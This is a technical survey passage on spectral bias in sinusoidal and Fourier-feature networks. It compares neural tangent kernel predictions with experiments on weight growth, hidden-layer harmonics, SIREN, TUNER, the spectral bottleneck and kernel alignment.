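The 128-cycle wave has an angular frequency of $128\pi\approx402$ radians per unit length, about 25 times $\omega=16$. The Nyquist frequency of the 512-pixel image was the same multiple of its recommended $\omega$, so the Gaussian kernel of a network with one hidden layer again gives the wave a weight of only $e^{-316}\approx10^{-137}$ relative to the lowest frequencies. The 32-cycle wave at $\omega=4$ gets the same weight. With a fixed kernel of this kind, neither wave would ever appear in the network's output.

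The prediction is also far off for the slower wave. At $\omega=16$, that wave's weight is $e^{-19.7}$, or about 3 in a billion, so learning it would take some 370 million times as long as learning the pattern learned fastest. After training for 10,000 times as long as that fastest pattern takes, the predicted cutoff is 69 radians per unit length, or 22 cycles across the image. The kernel therefore predicts that a network with $\omega=16$ learns neither wave, but the actual network learned both.

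The figure of $10^{-137}$ is not exact for a real image, because it applies to an endless wave, and a smooth kernel can fit a little of almost any pattern near an image's edges. Adam can also speed up learning in directions where plain gradient descent is slow. Neither effect seems likely to make up 137 orders of magnitude across the whole image. With this kernel, learning the 128-cycle wave by $t=10{,}000$ would require an $\omega$ of about 94, nearly six times the value that worked.

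Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, found a similar mismatch for Fourier features. Their formula for a network with a single layer of random sine and cosine units is also a Gaussian multiplied by a slowly varying factor. According to this formula, the input weights would need a standard deviation of about 100 to 1,000 to cover the high frequencies, but Tancik and colleagues had fitted fine image detail with values between 1 and 10. Li and Pathak concluded that the single-layer model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. When they computed the kernel with three infinitely wide ReLU layers on top of the features, values between 1 and 10 were enough.

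### How much depth can explain

When ReLU layers follow Fourier features, depth closes the gap even if the weights don't move, because the corner in the ReLU kernel makes the eigenvalues decay slowly, as $1/k^2$, at frequencies far above $\sigma$. Sine layers have no such corner, so it is less clear whether depth helps a sinusoidal network as much.

A second sine layer can be worked out with the layer-by-layer formula for the NTK. Let $\rho=e^{-\omega^2r^2/2}$ be the correlation between the first layer's outputs at two positions a distance $r$ apart, and suppose that the weighted sums entering the second layer start with variance 1. The average product of the second layer's derivatives is then

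$$\mathbb{E}[\cos u\cos u'] = e^{-1}\cosh\rho = e^{-1}\Big(1+\frac{\rho^2}{2!}+\frac{\rho^4}{4!}+\cdots\Big).$$

The formula multiplies this average by the first layer's kernel, which is itself roughly proportional to $\rho$. The result contains $\rho$, $\rho^3/2!$, $\rho^5/4!$ and so on. Each power $\rho^m$ is again a Gaussian, with $\sqrt m$ times the bandwidth. In two dimensions its contribution to the 128-cycle wave at $\omega=16$ is proportional to

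$$\frac{1}{(m-1)!\;m}\,e^{-316/m}.$$

Low powers contribute almost nothing because their band is too narrow, and high powers contribute little because their coefficients are tiny. The largest term is at $m=11$, and the sum is about $10^{-20}$.

One extra layer raises the weight of the wave by more than 110 orders of magnitude. The Gaussian approximation to a deep sinusoidal kernel is therefore useless far above the cutoff.

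With a weight of $10^{-20}$, the network still can't learn the wave in any realistic time. More layers would raise this value again by adding further high powers, and so would larger initial weights in the later layers. SIREN's original initialization, for example, already spreads the untrained network's output well beyond $\omega$. The conference version of the study that measured this spread, *A New Initialization to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural Networks* (Combette et al., 2026), reports that the choice of initial weights also strongly affects training through the NTK. Depth could therefore explain most of the gap in some networks but leave much of it unexplained in others.

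Fairly modest weight growth can supply the rest. In a network with one hidden layer, the first-layer weights would have to grow by a factor of 5.9 to bring the 128-cycle wave within the cutoff at $t=10{,}000$. Including the second layer reduces the factor to about 3.6. These figures assume that all the weights grow equally from the start, which is unlikely in practice. They are rough lower limits because the network would also need time to learn the wave after the growth.

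Later layers can also change during training and produce frequencies that the first layer does not contain. Novello, Aldana Moreno and colleagues analyse this process in *Tuning the Frequencies*, using an expansion in amplitudes and phases. Growth in the first layer is therefore only one plausible cause of the drops between loss levels.

### Fourier features that training does not improve

The frequencies in a Fourier encoding are the weights of a first layer with sine and cosine units, so if growing input weights widens the bandwidth effectively, training these frequencies should too. In 2020, Tancik and colleagues made the frequencies $b_j$ and amplitudes $a_j$ trainable and optimised them with Adam, together with all the other weights, on their image task.

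At all three starting scales tested, training hardly moved the frequencies from their initial values, and the results were no better than with a fixed encoding. This counts against any general claim that gradient descent finds the bandwidth a network needs, because at a badly chosen scale, changing the bandwidth would have improved the results.

The two findings may differ only because of the training settings. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps therefore roughly limits how far a weight can travel. Multiplying this limit by $\omega$ in a sinusoidal network, or by $2\pi$ in a Fourier encoding, converts it into a frequency.

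De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter do not state the optimiser settings for the two-wave image. For ordinary images, they used Adam with a learning rate of 0.003 for 10,000 steps. The comparison below with Tancik and colleagues' photograph settings assumes the two-wave runs were similar.

| | Sinusoidal network, $\omega=16$ | Fourier features, $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.001 |
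| Training steps | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Largest change in a weight | 30 | 2 |
| Multiplier from weight to angular frequency | 16 | $2\pi$ |
| Largest change in cycles across the image | 153 | 2 |
| Typical starting frequency in cycles across the image | 5 | 10 |

In the sinusoidal network, a unit's frequency could in principle grow from zero to more than 128 cycles, whereas a Fourier feature's frequency could change by only two cycles, a fifth of its typical starting value. These limits on change differ by a factor of about 76, so it is not surprising that one experiment showed growth and the other did not. For growth by a factor of 3.6 to 5.9, a typical weight in the sinusoidal network would move between 9% and 16% of the distance available to it.

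This comparison shows only how far the settings allowed a weight to move. A weight moves that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout training. If the sign were random at each step, the typical distance after 10,000 steps would be a hundredth of the limit, or 0.3, which would hardly affect the bandwidth.

There is a good reason to expect changing signs. Suppose the remaining error on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ is $\sin(Kx)$, and a single unit tries to match it with $v\sin(\kappa x)$. The overlap between the two waves is

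$$\int_{-1}^{1}\sin(\kappa x)\sin(Kx)\,dx=\frac{\sin(K-\kappa)}{K-\kappa}-\frac{\sin(K+\kappa)}{K+\kappa}.$$

For high frequencies the second term is small. The first has its main peak at $\kappa=K$, with smaller peaks and troughs on either side. Since $v$ can be positive or negative, the unit moves to the nearest peak or trough. It moves to the correct frequency only if its starting frequency differs from $K$ by less than $\pi$ radians per unit length, which is one cycle across the interval. Otherwise it stops at a smaller peak or trough after a short move.

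Gradient descent can therefore tune a single frequency only when it starts close to its target. An encoding with 256 random frequencies already has some near most of the waves in a photograph, and the gradient doesn't push the rest in a consistent direction. This would explain why the frequencies in the experiment by Tancik and colleagues stayed where they started, and it suggests that they might have done so even with a larger learning rate. It also makes it unlikely that units in the two-wave experiment moved individually from 5 cycles to 128. General growth of the layer's weights, driven by what the later layers require, seems more likely.

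### Growing frequencies in reinforcement learning

Clearer cases of growth come from reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns from rewards how to act. Many agents contain a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward of an action. The critic's training targets depend partly on its earlier predictions, so they contain errors that can feed back into later targets. Li and Pathak wanted a critic with a narrow bandwidth, which would learn the smooth part of the targets and filter out most of the noise.

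The first layer of the agent's network computes $\sin(2\pi Bx)$ and $\cos(2\pi Bx)$ and passes them on with the original input $x$. The entries of the matrix $B$ are trainable, and they start with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.01 when the agent controls a simulated robot from measurements of its joints. Agents with this layer learned clearly faster than ordinary ReLU networks on six of eight such tasks and slightly faster on the other two.

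Training the frequencies did help here. Li and Pathak compared trainable and fixed versions of $B$ on four tasks, and learning was worse with the fixed version on all four. The difference grew with the number of input dimensions. In two dimensions, a few hundred random waves cover all directions fairly well, but in dozens of dimensions a random wave is unlikely to run in a useful direction. Training can then help by changing the waves' directions as well as their frequencies, so the advantage of a trainable $B$ is weak evidence about bandwidth.

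Their measurements of $B$ are more direct. In most of the robot tasks, the standard deviation of its entries grew by a factor of 30 to 100, from 0.001 or 0.003 to about 0.1. When the agent learned from camera images, it reached about 0.5. These results contradict Li and Pathak's statement in the main text that the variance stays quite similar to its initial value. In the appendix, they acknowledge the increase and suggest that it could be useful, since an agent with more data needs less smoothing.

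The limit on how far weights can move did not constrain these runs. At their learning rate of 0.0001, Adam can move a weight by 0.1 in about 1,000 steps, and agents of this kind train for far longer. The weights also started so close to zero that a small absolute change was a large relative one. In the image experiment by Tancik and colleagues, by contrast, the weights started large and could move only a little.

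Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues examined the growth more systematically in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Another group had published a similar first layer in 2022 but gave the opposite explanation for its success, that it learned high frequencies. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained both designs on three robot tasks from a range of initial frequencies, with five runs for each setting. They defined a unit's frequency as the number of full cycles it passes through over the data, which is the range of the unit's weighted sum divided by $2\pi$.

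Both designs ended at similar frequencies however they were initialised, and those frequencies were far above most of the starting values. The standard deviation of the first-layer weights converged in the same way. This second measurement matters because an agent that explores more widely sees more varied inputs, which would increase the number of cycles even if the weights stayed fixed. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute most of the increase to general growth in the size of the weights, which is common in reinforcement learning.

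The growth also made the networks with sine units more sensitive to noise. When the researchers added noise to the agent's observations, these networks lost much of their advantage over ReLU networks, as one would expect from a filter that has become too wide. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, partly held the frequencies down. Agents trained with it still learned quickly and coped better with noise.

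The initial bandwidth largely determines the outcome of a short image fit, but in these long runs it had little influence by the end, although very high starting frequencies still made early performance much worse. Reinforcement learning targets keep changing, which may make the weights grow more than a fixed image would. The final bandwidth was also wider than was good for the agent under noise, so growing weights do not reliably settle at the bandwidth that generalises best.

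### Larger weights in ReLU networks

Weights also grow as ReLU networks learn high frequencies. In their experiment with ten sine waves, Rahaman and colleagues recorded each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The norms rose as the network fitted higher frequencies, both when the sine waves had equal amplitudes and when their amplitudes increased with frequency.

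Rahaman and colleagues explain this through the slope of the network's output. A wave with amplitude 1 and 50 cycles per unit length has a maximum slope of $2\pi\times50\approx314$. The slope of a ReLU network cannot exceed the product of its layers' spectral norms. In a network with six weight matrices, doubling each norm raises this limit by a factor of 64. They argue that because the weights grow only gradually, the network can fit steep functions, and therefore high frequencies, only later in training.

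Increasing the input weights affects ReLU and sine layers differently. Because $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for any positive $c$, multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by $c>1$ makes its output steeper but leaves its corner in place. In a sine unit, the same change adds more cycles over the same input range. Larger input weights allow a ReLU network to represent steeper functions and change the balance between the terms of its kernel, but they do not simply stretch its frequency band.

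The growth could also be a result of fitting high frequencies, not a cause. An experiment by Rahaman and colleagues bears on this. They limited the size of each weight while training networks with six layers of 64 units to fit a single narrow spike, which contains all frequencies in equal strength. After 60,000 steps of Adam, networks with a tight limit had failed to learn the high frequencies, while networks with a looser limit had learned more of them. Adding layers also helped considerably, and adding units to each layer helped much less.

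This is stronger evidence than the rising norms because it comes from changing the weights and observing the effect. It shows that these networks needed large weights to fit the spike. However, it does not separate the effect of the first layer's weights from that of the others, and a tight limit on the weights may leave the network unable to represent a sharp spike at all, whatever its kernel or training time.

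### Separating depth from weight growth

For sinusoidal networks, the simplest control is to repeat the two-wave experiment with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. If a network with $\omega=16$ still learned the 128-cycle wave, growth in the first-layer weights could not be necessary. If it learned only one of the two waves, the result would strongly support the explanation by de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter.

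Freezing the first layer also removes its contribution to the kernel, which is large when $\omega$ is large. A fairer version would let the first layer train but rescale its weights after every step to keep their overall size constant. The units could then still turn towards a useful direction, but without the overall growth in weights. Another run could train the linear approximation of the same finite network around its starting weights. This keeps the full kernel, including all the effects of depth, and prevents it from changing. If the linear model also learned the wave, depth alone would be enough.

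De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter came close to running the first of these controls when they fitted audio recordings. They gave the first layer a learning rate of 0.000001, so a weight with a starting size of around 1 could change by at most about 0.01 in 10,000 steps. The first layer's band was practically fixed, and the networks still fitted the recordings with an $\omega$ near one eighth of the Nyquist frequency.

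This may not be evidence against the need for growth, because audio is an easy case. For the recording of Bach, with $\omega=15{,}000$ and coordinates from $-1$ to $1$, even the simple Gaussian kernel has a cutoff of about 20,000 cycles at $t=10{,}000$. That is about a seventh of the Nyquist frequency, but music usually has most of its energy in the lowest part of its spectrum, so the network may not have needed a wider band. The two-wave image has half of its energy at a single frequency far above the predicted cutoff, so fitting it with a frozen first layer would be a much harder test.

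## How hidden layers create new frequencies, and when training stalls

Training can widen the bandwidth of a sinusoidal network even when the first layer is frozen. Each hidden layer takes the sine of a weighted sum of waves, and the sine of a wave contains higher frequencies than the wave itself. The hidden weights set the strength of these new frequencies, and training can change those weights.

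### The sine of a sine

Take a single wave, $\sin x$, multiply it by a hidden weight $a$ and apply the sine again. For small $a$, the result follows from $\sin u\approx u-u^3/6$ and the identity $\sin^3x=\tfrac14(3\sin x-\sin3x)$. The cube produces a wave of three times the original frequency, with an amplitude of about $a^3/24$. Novello (2022), in *Understanding Sinusoidal Neural Networks*, starts from the exact version, a classical formula:

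$$\sin(a\sin x)=2J_1(a)\sin x+2J_3(a)\sin3x+2J_5(a)\sin5x+\cdots,\qquad J_k(a)=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi\cos(kt-a\sin t)\,dt.$$

The functions $J_k$ are Bessel functions, and the waves at multiples of the original frequency are its harmonics. Their amplitudes, ignoring signs, are:

| Hidden weight $a$ | Original frequency | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.000003 |
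| 3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

With $a=1$, the second sine hardly changes the wave. With $a=3$, the third harmonic is almost as strong as the original frequency, and with $a=5$ it is stronger. Novello proves that each harmonic has a smaller amplitude than the one before it when $|a| < \pi/2$. Increasing a hidden weight adds multiples of the original frequency without shifting it, whereas increasing a first-layer weight changes the frequency itself.

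### Sums of many waves

A real hidden unit receives $m$ waves with different frequencies $\omega_j$ and phases $\varphi_j$, and it has a bias $b$. Novello and colleagues give the general expansion:

$$\sin\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\sin(\omega_jx+\varphi_j)+b\Big)=\sum_{k\in\mathbb Z^m}\alpha_k\,\sin\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m k_j(\omega_jx+\varphi_j)+b\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\prod_{j=1}^mJ_{k_j}(a_j).$$

Each $k$ is a list of $m$ integers, so the new frequencies are all the sums and differences of integer multiples of the input frequencies. For example, inputs at 1 and 20 cycles also give 19 and 21. If both weights are 1 and the unit has a suitable bias, the wave at 21 cycles can have an amplitude of up to 0.39. Without a bias, every combination whose integers add up to an even number cancels out, including this one.

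Further layers add no frequencies to this list, because any combination of these combinations is already on it. But they do change the amplitudes, which matters because a frequency with an amplitude of $10^{-20}$ is effectively absent.

The size of each amplitude has a simple upper bound:

$$|\alpha_k|\le\prod_{j=1}^m\frac{(|a_j|/2)^{|k_j|}}{|k_j|!}.$$

The bound covers one combination at a time, and a wide layer has an enormous number of them. In a SIREN layer with 256 inputs, every weight starts below 0.16, so each new wave is tiny. Their total is not. The weighted sum $u$ of so many random waves is roughly Gaussian, with a variance $q$ of 1 at the start. Comparing the average squared slope of $\sin u$ with its average squared size shows that the second sine multiplies the mean squared frequency by

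$$q\,\frac{\mathbb E[\cos^2u]}{\mathbb E[\sin^2u]}=q\,\frac{1+e^{-2q}}{1-e^{-2q}}.$$

For $q=1$, the typical frequency rises by 15%. If all the hidden weights triple, $q$ becomes 9 and the typical frequency is three times that of the incoming waves, even though no weight exceeds 0.46. So modest growth across a whole layer can widen the band considerably.

Cho, Yoo and Jin (2026), in *Recurrent Sinusoidal INRs for Efficient High-Fidelity Representation*, measured this widening by applying the same random sine layer eight times in a row. The share of frequencies with noticeable strength in the hidden units rose from 26.5% to 94.6%, and the average strength of the highest frequencies, relative to the constant part of the signal, rose from 0.022 to 0.101. In a trained network, that relative strength fell from 0.020 to 0.011 over the eight steps, so although repeated sines can create high frequencies,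 training determines how much of them remains.

### Holding the band fixed during training

SIREN limits its frequencies only at the start of training, because its hidden weights can grow later. Novello and colleagues propose TUNER, which controls the frequency band throughout training.

TUNER restricts the network to functions with a fixed period, so every frequency is a whole number of cycles per period. It chooses the input frequencies before training and freezes them. About 70% of them are low, and the rest form a sparse grid up to a limit, by default a third of the Nyquist frequency. The low frequencies let the network fill in the gaps around the high ones, as when 1 combines with 20 to produce 19 and 21. The list always includes a single cycle along each axis, because some choices of input frequencies leave others that the network can never produce. For example, if every input frequency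 has an odd number of cycles along both axes, no combination has an odd number along one axis and an even number along the other.

After every training step, TUNER also clamps each hidden weight to a fixed range. Weights that multiply low input frequencies can reach about 1 or 1.5. Weights that multiply high input frequencies have much tighter limits, 0.05 in some tests, because even the third harmonic of a high frequency could lie beyond the Nyquist frequency.

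Novello and colleagues trained both methods on 90% of the pixels of photographs and tested them on the other 10%. The Nyquist frequency was 256 cycles. With 416 units in each layer, the scores in decibels were:

| Highest input frequency | SIREN, training pixels | SIREN, held-out pixels | TUNER, training pixels | TUNER, held-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| 171 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 34.4 | 33.1 |
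| 256 | 24.7 | 22.3 | 41.2 | 33.2 |

With a well-chosen limit, the two methods are almost equal. TUNER's advantage is that a badly chosen limit does little harm.

Novello and colleagues attribute SIREN's drops in score to overfitting, but its score on the training pixels falls too. A shortage of low frequencies probably contributes. If 416 frequencies are spread evenly up to 256 cycles along each axis, only about three lie below 21 cycles on both axes, compared with about 25 when the limit is 85 cycles.

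The choice of input frequencies also accounts for most of TUNER's gain on pixels. That choice alone raised the average score from 32.2 to 36.2 dB. Clamping the hidden weights added between 0.4 and 2.2 dB in a separate comparison, and only 0.1 dB in networks with two hidden layers after 200 steps.

Clamping matters more for the slope of the image, where it improved the score by 2.5 to 11.3 dB. The networks never saw the slope in training. This improvement is good evidence that unrestrained hidden weights create unwanted high frequencies, since the networks with and without clamping used the same kind of input frequencies. The resulting filter is still soft, and some energy remains outside the band.

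### Depth and the initial weights

In their study of SIREN's initial weights, Combette and colleagues object that TUNER controls the spectrum only by trial and error and needs adjusting for each problem. They look instead at how gradients change from layer to layer before training. If $z$ is a unit's weighted sum and $n$ the width, each sine layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\;\mathbb E[\cos^2z].$$

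For SIREN's original weights, the first factor is 2 and the second settles at about 0.6, so the gradient's mean square grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer. The average eigenvalue of the NTK is a sum of squared gradients over all the weights, so it also grows exponentially with depth. By the paper's formula, it is about 275 times as large with 32 layers as with 4. Measurements on untrained networks of width 256 confirmed the exponential growth.

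Halving the variance of the later weights, as they propose, removes this growth. The first factor becomes 1, and the second approaches 1 because the weighted sums shrink slowly with depth. In theory, the average eigenvalue should then grow only in proportion to depth. In the measurements it seemed to level off instead, which Combette and colleagues attribute to the slow approach to the limit.

Larger eigenvalues alone would only speed up training, but the network's output and the kernel's eigenvectors also change. The squared slope of the output grows by 1.2 per layer, in line with its widening spectrum. In deep networks with the original weights, the leading eigenvectors contain higher and higher frequencies, and the usual order from low to high breaks down. Of the four weight schemes tested, only the one with halved variance and zero biases preserved this order, for frequencies below $\omega$.

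Combette and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on NTK-based explanations of spectral bias. The doubt applies to the assumption that the kernel is a low-pass filter, not to the decay formula.

In deep networks, the new weights usually gave better predictions between samples for sound, images and wind data. But the original weights appeared to do best for Burgers' equation, whose solution has a sharp front, and the new weights severely reduced accuracy in networks only 32 units wide.

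### When the output collapses to zero

A sinusoidal network can fail because it has too many high frequencies. Chandravamsi, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the opposite failure, in which the network learns almost nothing. They made eight artificial signals of 150,000 samples each by removing progressively more low frequencies from a broadband signal. SIREN's accuracy declined over the first four signals, and its output stayed close to zero on the later ones, even though part of their spectrum lay within the network's range.

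The same thing happened with a real recording, tetris.wav. After 30,000 passes through the data, a SIREN with four hidden layers of 222 units scored 13.4 dB, and its output was close to silence. A larger network did not solve the problem, and ordinary versions of several other coordinate networks failed in the same way.

The frequency setting explains some of this. With coordinates from $-1$ to $1$, the recording has a Nyquist frequency of 75,000 cycles across its length. The tuning rule of de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter sets $\omega$ to an eighth of this number, or about 9,400, but the network used 3,000. The setting does not explain everything, because in separate tests on a smaller network, raising the first-layer frequency as high as 30,000 brought the score to only about 23.5 dB.

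*Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Implicit Neural Representations* (Chandravamsi, Shenoy and Frankel, 2025) compared the hidden layers before and after training. On a recording of Bach, which is mostly low-frequency, the weighted sums spread over a wider range during training, and their spectra changed after the second layer. Growth in the hidden weights would have this effect. On tetris.wav, the energy inside the network stayed at low frequencies, far from the target's spectrum.

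### The kernel during the collapse

To follow the kernel through training, Chandravamsi and colleagues fitted two simple targets, each a sum of three sine waves. The waves lay at 25%, 50% and 75% of the Nyquist frequency in one target, and at 85%, 90% and 95% in the other. The network had five layers of 128 units. During training they computed

$$S(k)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,|\hat v_i(k)|^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the empirical NTK and $\hat v_i(k)$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in eigenvector $i$. If the remaining error were a single wave of frequency $k$, $S(k)$ would be proportional to the rate at which it starts to shrink.

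The network learned the slower target, and $S(k)$ rose at the relevant frequencies. For the faster target, $S(k)$ fell steadily and the output stayed near zero.

The printed settings make it hard to tell which target was inside the initial band. With those settings, even the lowest-frequency wave has about 8,200 cycles per unit length, some 170 times the highest frequency in the first layer. Unless the scale is a misprint, the hidden layers must have created the higher frequencies.

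A fixed kernel cannot reproduce either change, or predict the growth of harmonics that TUNER is designed to limit, because its $S(k)$ stays constant during training. But SIREN's initial kernel does predict that the high frequencies will not be learned in a realistic time, because its $S(k)$ is concentrated at low frequencies.

Chandravamsi and colleagues found that the network failed to learn even the low frequencies of tetris.wav, whereas the decay formula predicts that a fixed low-pass kernel would learn these and leave out the rest. They argue that a mismatch between the spectra of the target and the network blocks learning at every frequency, and call this failure a spectral bottleneck.

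The kernel's decline may begin with the output weights. When the network's random initial output is uncorrelated with the target, shrinking these weights lowers the loss quickly. The gradient for every hidden weight is proportional to the output weights, so if they shrink tenfold, the hidden layers' contribution to the kernel falls a hundredfold. Recording the size of the output weights during training would test this.

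It would not explain the missing low frequencies, since the output layer could still combine the slow waves already present in the last hidden layer. The optimiser may be responsible. Adam uses a separate step size for each parameter, which couples the components of the error even if the kernel is fixed. If training uses small random batches, the unlearned high frequencies also add noise to every gradient and can swamp a weak low-frequency signal. Training the linear approximation of the same network with the same optimiser and batches would show whether the kernel has to change for the low frequencies to be lost.

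The decibel score also can't show whether the network learned the low frequencies. If they carry 1% of a recording's energy, learning them perfectly improves the score by only 0.04 dB. The evidence that they are missing comes from the output's spectrum.

### Adding noise to the initial weights

Chandravamsi and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding Gaussian noise to the initial weights of the first two layers. The noise has standard deviation $s_0/\omega$ in the first layer and $s_1/\omega$ in the second. Both depend on the target's average frequency $\psi$, as a fraction of the Nyquist frequency. For single-channel audio the rule is

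$$s_0=3500\,\big(1-e^{-5\psi}\big),\qquad s_1=3\psi,$$

with a minus sign in the exponent that the printed formula omits. In a layer with $d$ inputs, the noise raises the standard deviation of the second layer's weighted sums from 1 to $\sqrt{1+ds_1^2/2}$. This is almost the same as multiplying that layer's $\omega$ by the same factor.

Most of the extra bandwidth comes from the second layer. For a recording with $\psi=0.5$ and a network with 222 units per layer, the noise in the first layer gives its frequencies a standard deviation of about 3,200 radians per unit length, less than twice the value for a standard SIREN with an $\omega$ of 3,000. In the second layer, the standard deviation of the weighted sums rises to about 16, so the typical frequency after that layer is about 51,000 radians per unit length, compared with about 2,000 in the standard network. The target's average frequency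 is about 118,000. The repair uses large hidden weights to generate high frequencies, but sets those weights before training begins.

The noise also changes the initial kernel as intended. Its eigenvalues fall more slowly, and $S(k)$ spreads over the whole spectrum. Chandravamsi and colleagues tested the method on 11 recordings, with these scores in decibels:

| Network | tetris.wav | Bach | Average of 11 recordings |
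|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 13.4 | 59.4 | 34.8 |
| FINER | 13.6 | 64.5 | 46.2 |
| SIREN with random Fourier features | 38.1 | 41.8 | 44.0 |
| FINER++ (FINER with a wider range of initial biases) | 52.2 | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| SIREN with noise in the initial weights | 62.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 |

The gain is largest where the standard network collapsed. On the Bach recording, which the standard network already fitted well, the noise helped by only 1 dB and FINER did better. Three quite different changes made it possible to fit tetris.wav, and all of them broaden the network's initial frequency range. This supports the view that a spectral mismatch causes the failure.

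However, the successful networks did not rely only on a better fixed kernel. When Chandravamsi and colleagues trained a network with noisy initial weights on tetris.wav, the spectra of its deeper layers moved towards that of the target, while those in the standard SIREN hardly changed.

These scores measure how well each network reproduces the samples it trained on, not the sound between them. The networks had about as many weights as samples, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. Memorisation is harmful when removing noise from recordings, and on that task the networks with noisy weights scored between 0.02 and 2.3 dB higher than FINER++ on four clips. The rule for choosing $s_0$ and $s_1$ requires the spectrum of the clean signal, so it doesn't apply directly to this task. Chandravamsi and colleagues instead searched for a suitable $s_0$ and held $s_1$ at 0.001, which leaves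 the second layer almost unchanged.

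## How the kernel adapts to the target during training

Many networks adapt to their target during training, as the one that fitted tetris.wav did. Their kernels become more aligned with the target (kernel alignment), and their eigenvalues usually grow. A two-layer linear network is simple enough to show how this happens.

### A two-layer linear network

The network is $f(x)=a\cdot Wx$, where the matrix $W$ holds the first layer's weights and the vector $a$ holds the output weights. Its output is linear in the input but contains products of weights from the two layers, so its kernel can change. Let the target be $s\,\beta\cdot x$, where the unit vector $\beta$ gives the direction that matters and $s$ gives the target's size. Suppose also that the data are whitened, which means that the inputs vary equally in every direction. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel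 Learners*, give the kernel at any point in training:

$$K(x,x') = x^\top W^\top W x' + |a|^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

If both layers start with small random weights, the output is close to zero and the error is almost the whole target. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}\approx s\,W\beta,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}\approx s\,a\,\beta^\top.$$

The first layer changes only along $\beta$, and the larger one layer becomes, the faster the other grows. Both therefore grow exponentially along the target direction, at rate $s$. After a few multiples of $1/s$, this growth outweighs the random starting weights. The network then computes $p\,\beta\cdot x$, where $p$ is still small, and its kernel is

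$$K(x,x')\approx p\;x^\top\big(I+\beta\beta^\top\big)x'.$$

The target pattern $\beta\cdot x$ now has eigenvalue $2p$, and every other linear pattern has eigenvalue $p$. Since $p$ is the product of the two layers' sizes, the eigenvalue grows together with the output:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p\,(s-p).$$

When $s=1$ and $p=0.0001$, the network would take about 3,500 units of time to learn half the target if the kernel stopped changing at this point. With the changing kernel, it takes 4.6. The kernel's turn towards the target contributes only a factor of two to this speedup, and the rest comes from growth in the kernel's overall size.

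### Turning before the loss falls

In this example the kernel turns while the output is still almost zero, an effect that Atanasov and colleagues call silent alignment. They show that the turn takes a time of about $1/s$, while the loss starts to fall only after about $\tfrac1s\ln(s/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights therefore separate the two phases more clearly. After the turn, the kernel changes only in size, which does not affect the result of kernel regression, so the trained network computes the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel.

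To look for this in nonlinear networks, Atanasov and colleagues measured the alignment between the kernel matrix $K$ and the list of labels $y$,

$$A=\frac{y^\top K y}{\|K\|_F\,|y|^2},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by it makes $A$ independent of the kernel's size. They trained a ReLU network with two layers on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The alignment rose and levelled off by about time 50, but the loss and the size of the kernel began to change only at about time 300. On new images, regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions, while regression with the initial kernel did not. A residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened photographs gave similar results.

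Whitening matters because the first layer's early growth depends on the data as well as the target. If the inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the layer initially grows along $\Sigma\beta$ rather than $\beta$. Suppose the target depends equally on two input directions, one with 100 times the variance of the other. Early growth is then 100 times as strong in the first direction, but the finished network must weight both equally, so the kernel has to keep rotating while the loss falls. Atanasov and colleagues found that without whitening, the final kernel no longer reproduced the trained network accurately. Most of the variance in raw photographs is at low spatial frequencies, so silent alignment is probably weaker in ordinary image training.

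### Alignment in ordinary training

The first detailed measurements came from networks with standard starting weights and no whitening. Kopitkov and Indelman (*Neural Spectrum Alignment*, 2019) trained a coordinate network to reproduce the Mona Lisa from 10,000 randomly placed points. The network had six layers of 256 units and used leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. They ran gradient descent for 600,000 steps, lowered the learning rate every 100,000 steps, and computed the eigenvectors of the empirical NTK during training.

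The kernel's leading eigenvectors contained more and more of the target as training progressed, and they spanned almost all of the network's output throughout. Deep networks aligned more strongly than shallow, wide ones with a similar number of weights, and they trained better. Kopitkov and Indelman saw the same alignment with other datasets, losses and optimisers.

The eigenvalues grew throughout training, with an extra rise after each cut in the learning rate. The largest eigenvalue was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so their product, which sets how fast the network learns the corresponding pattern per step, stayed about the same. The target was easier to learn because more of it lay in the leading eigenvectors.

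In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon (2021) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 500 units to tell odd digits from even ones. It learned much faster than it would have with its initial kernel frozen. The frozen kernel was still slower when they scaled it up to the final kernel's size for the whole of training, which gave it an unfair advantage. The change in the kernel's eigenvectors or their relative eigenvalues therefore mattered too, whereas in the linear example almost all of the acceleration came from the kernel's size.

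Shan and Bordelon also study an idealised learner whose features move in whatever direction most reduces the error after the next step, at a speed set by a constant $\gamma$. If $r_t$ is the list of errors and the output starts at zero, the kernel matrix at time $t$ is

$$K_t = K_0+\gamma\,\big(yy^\top-r_t r_t^\top\big),$$

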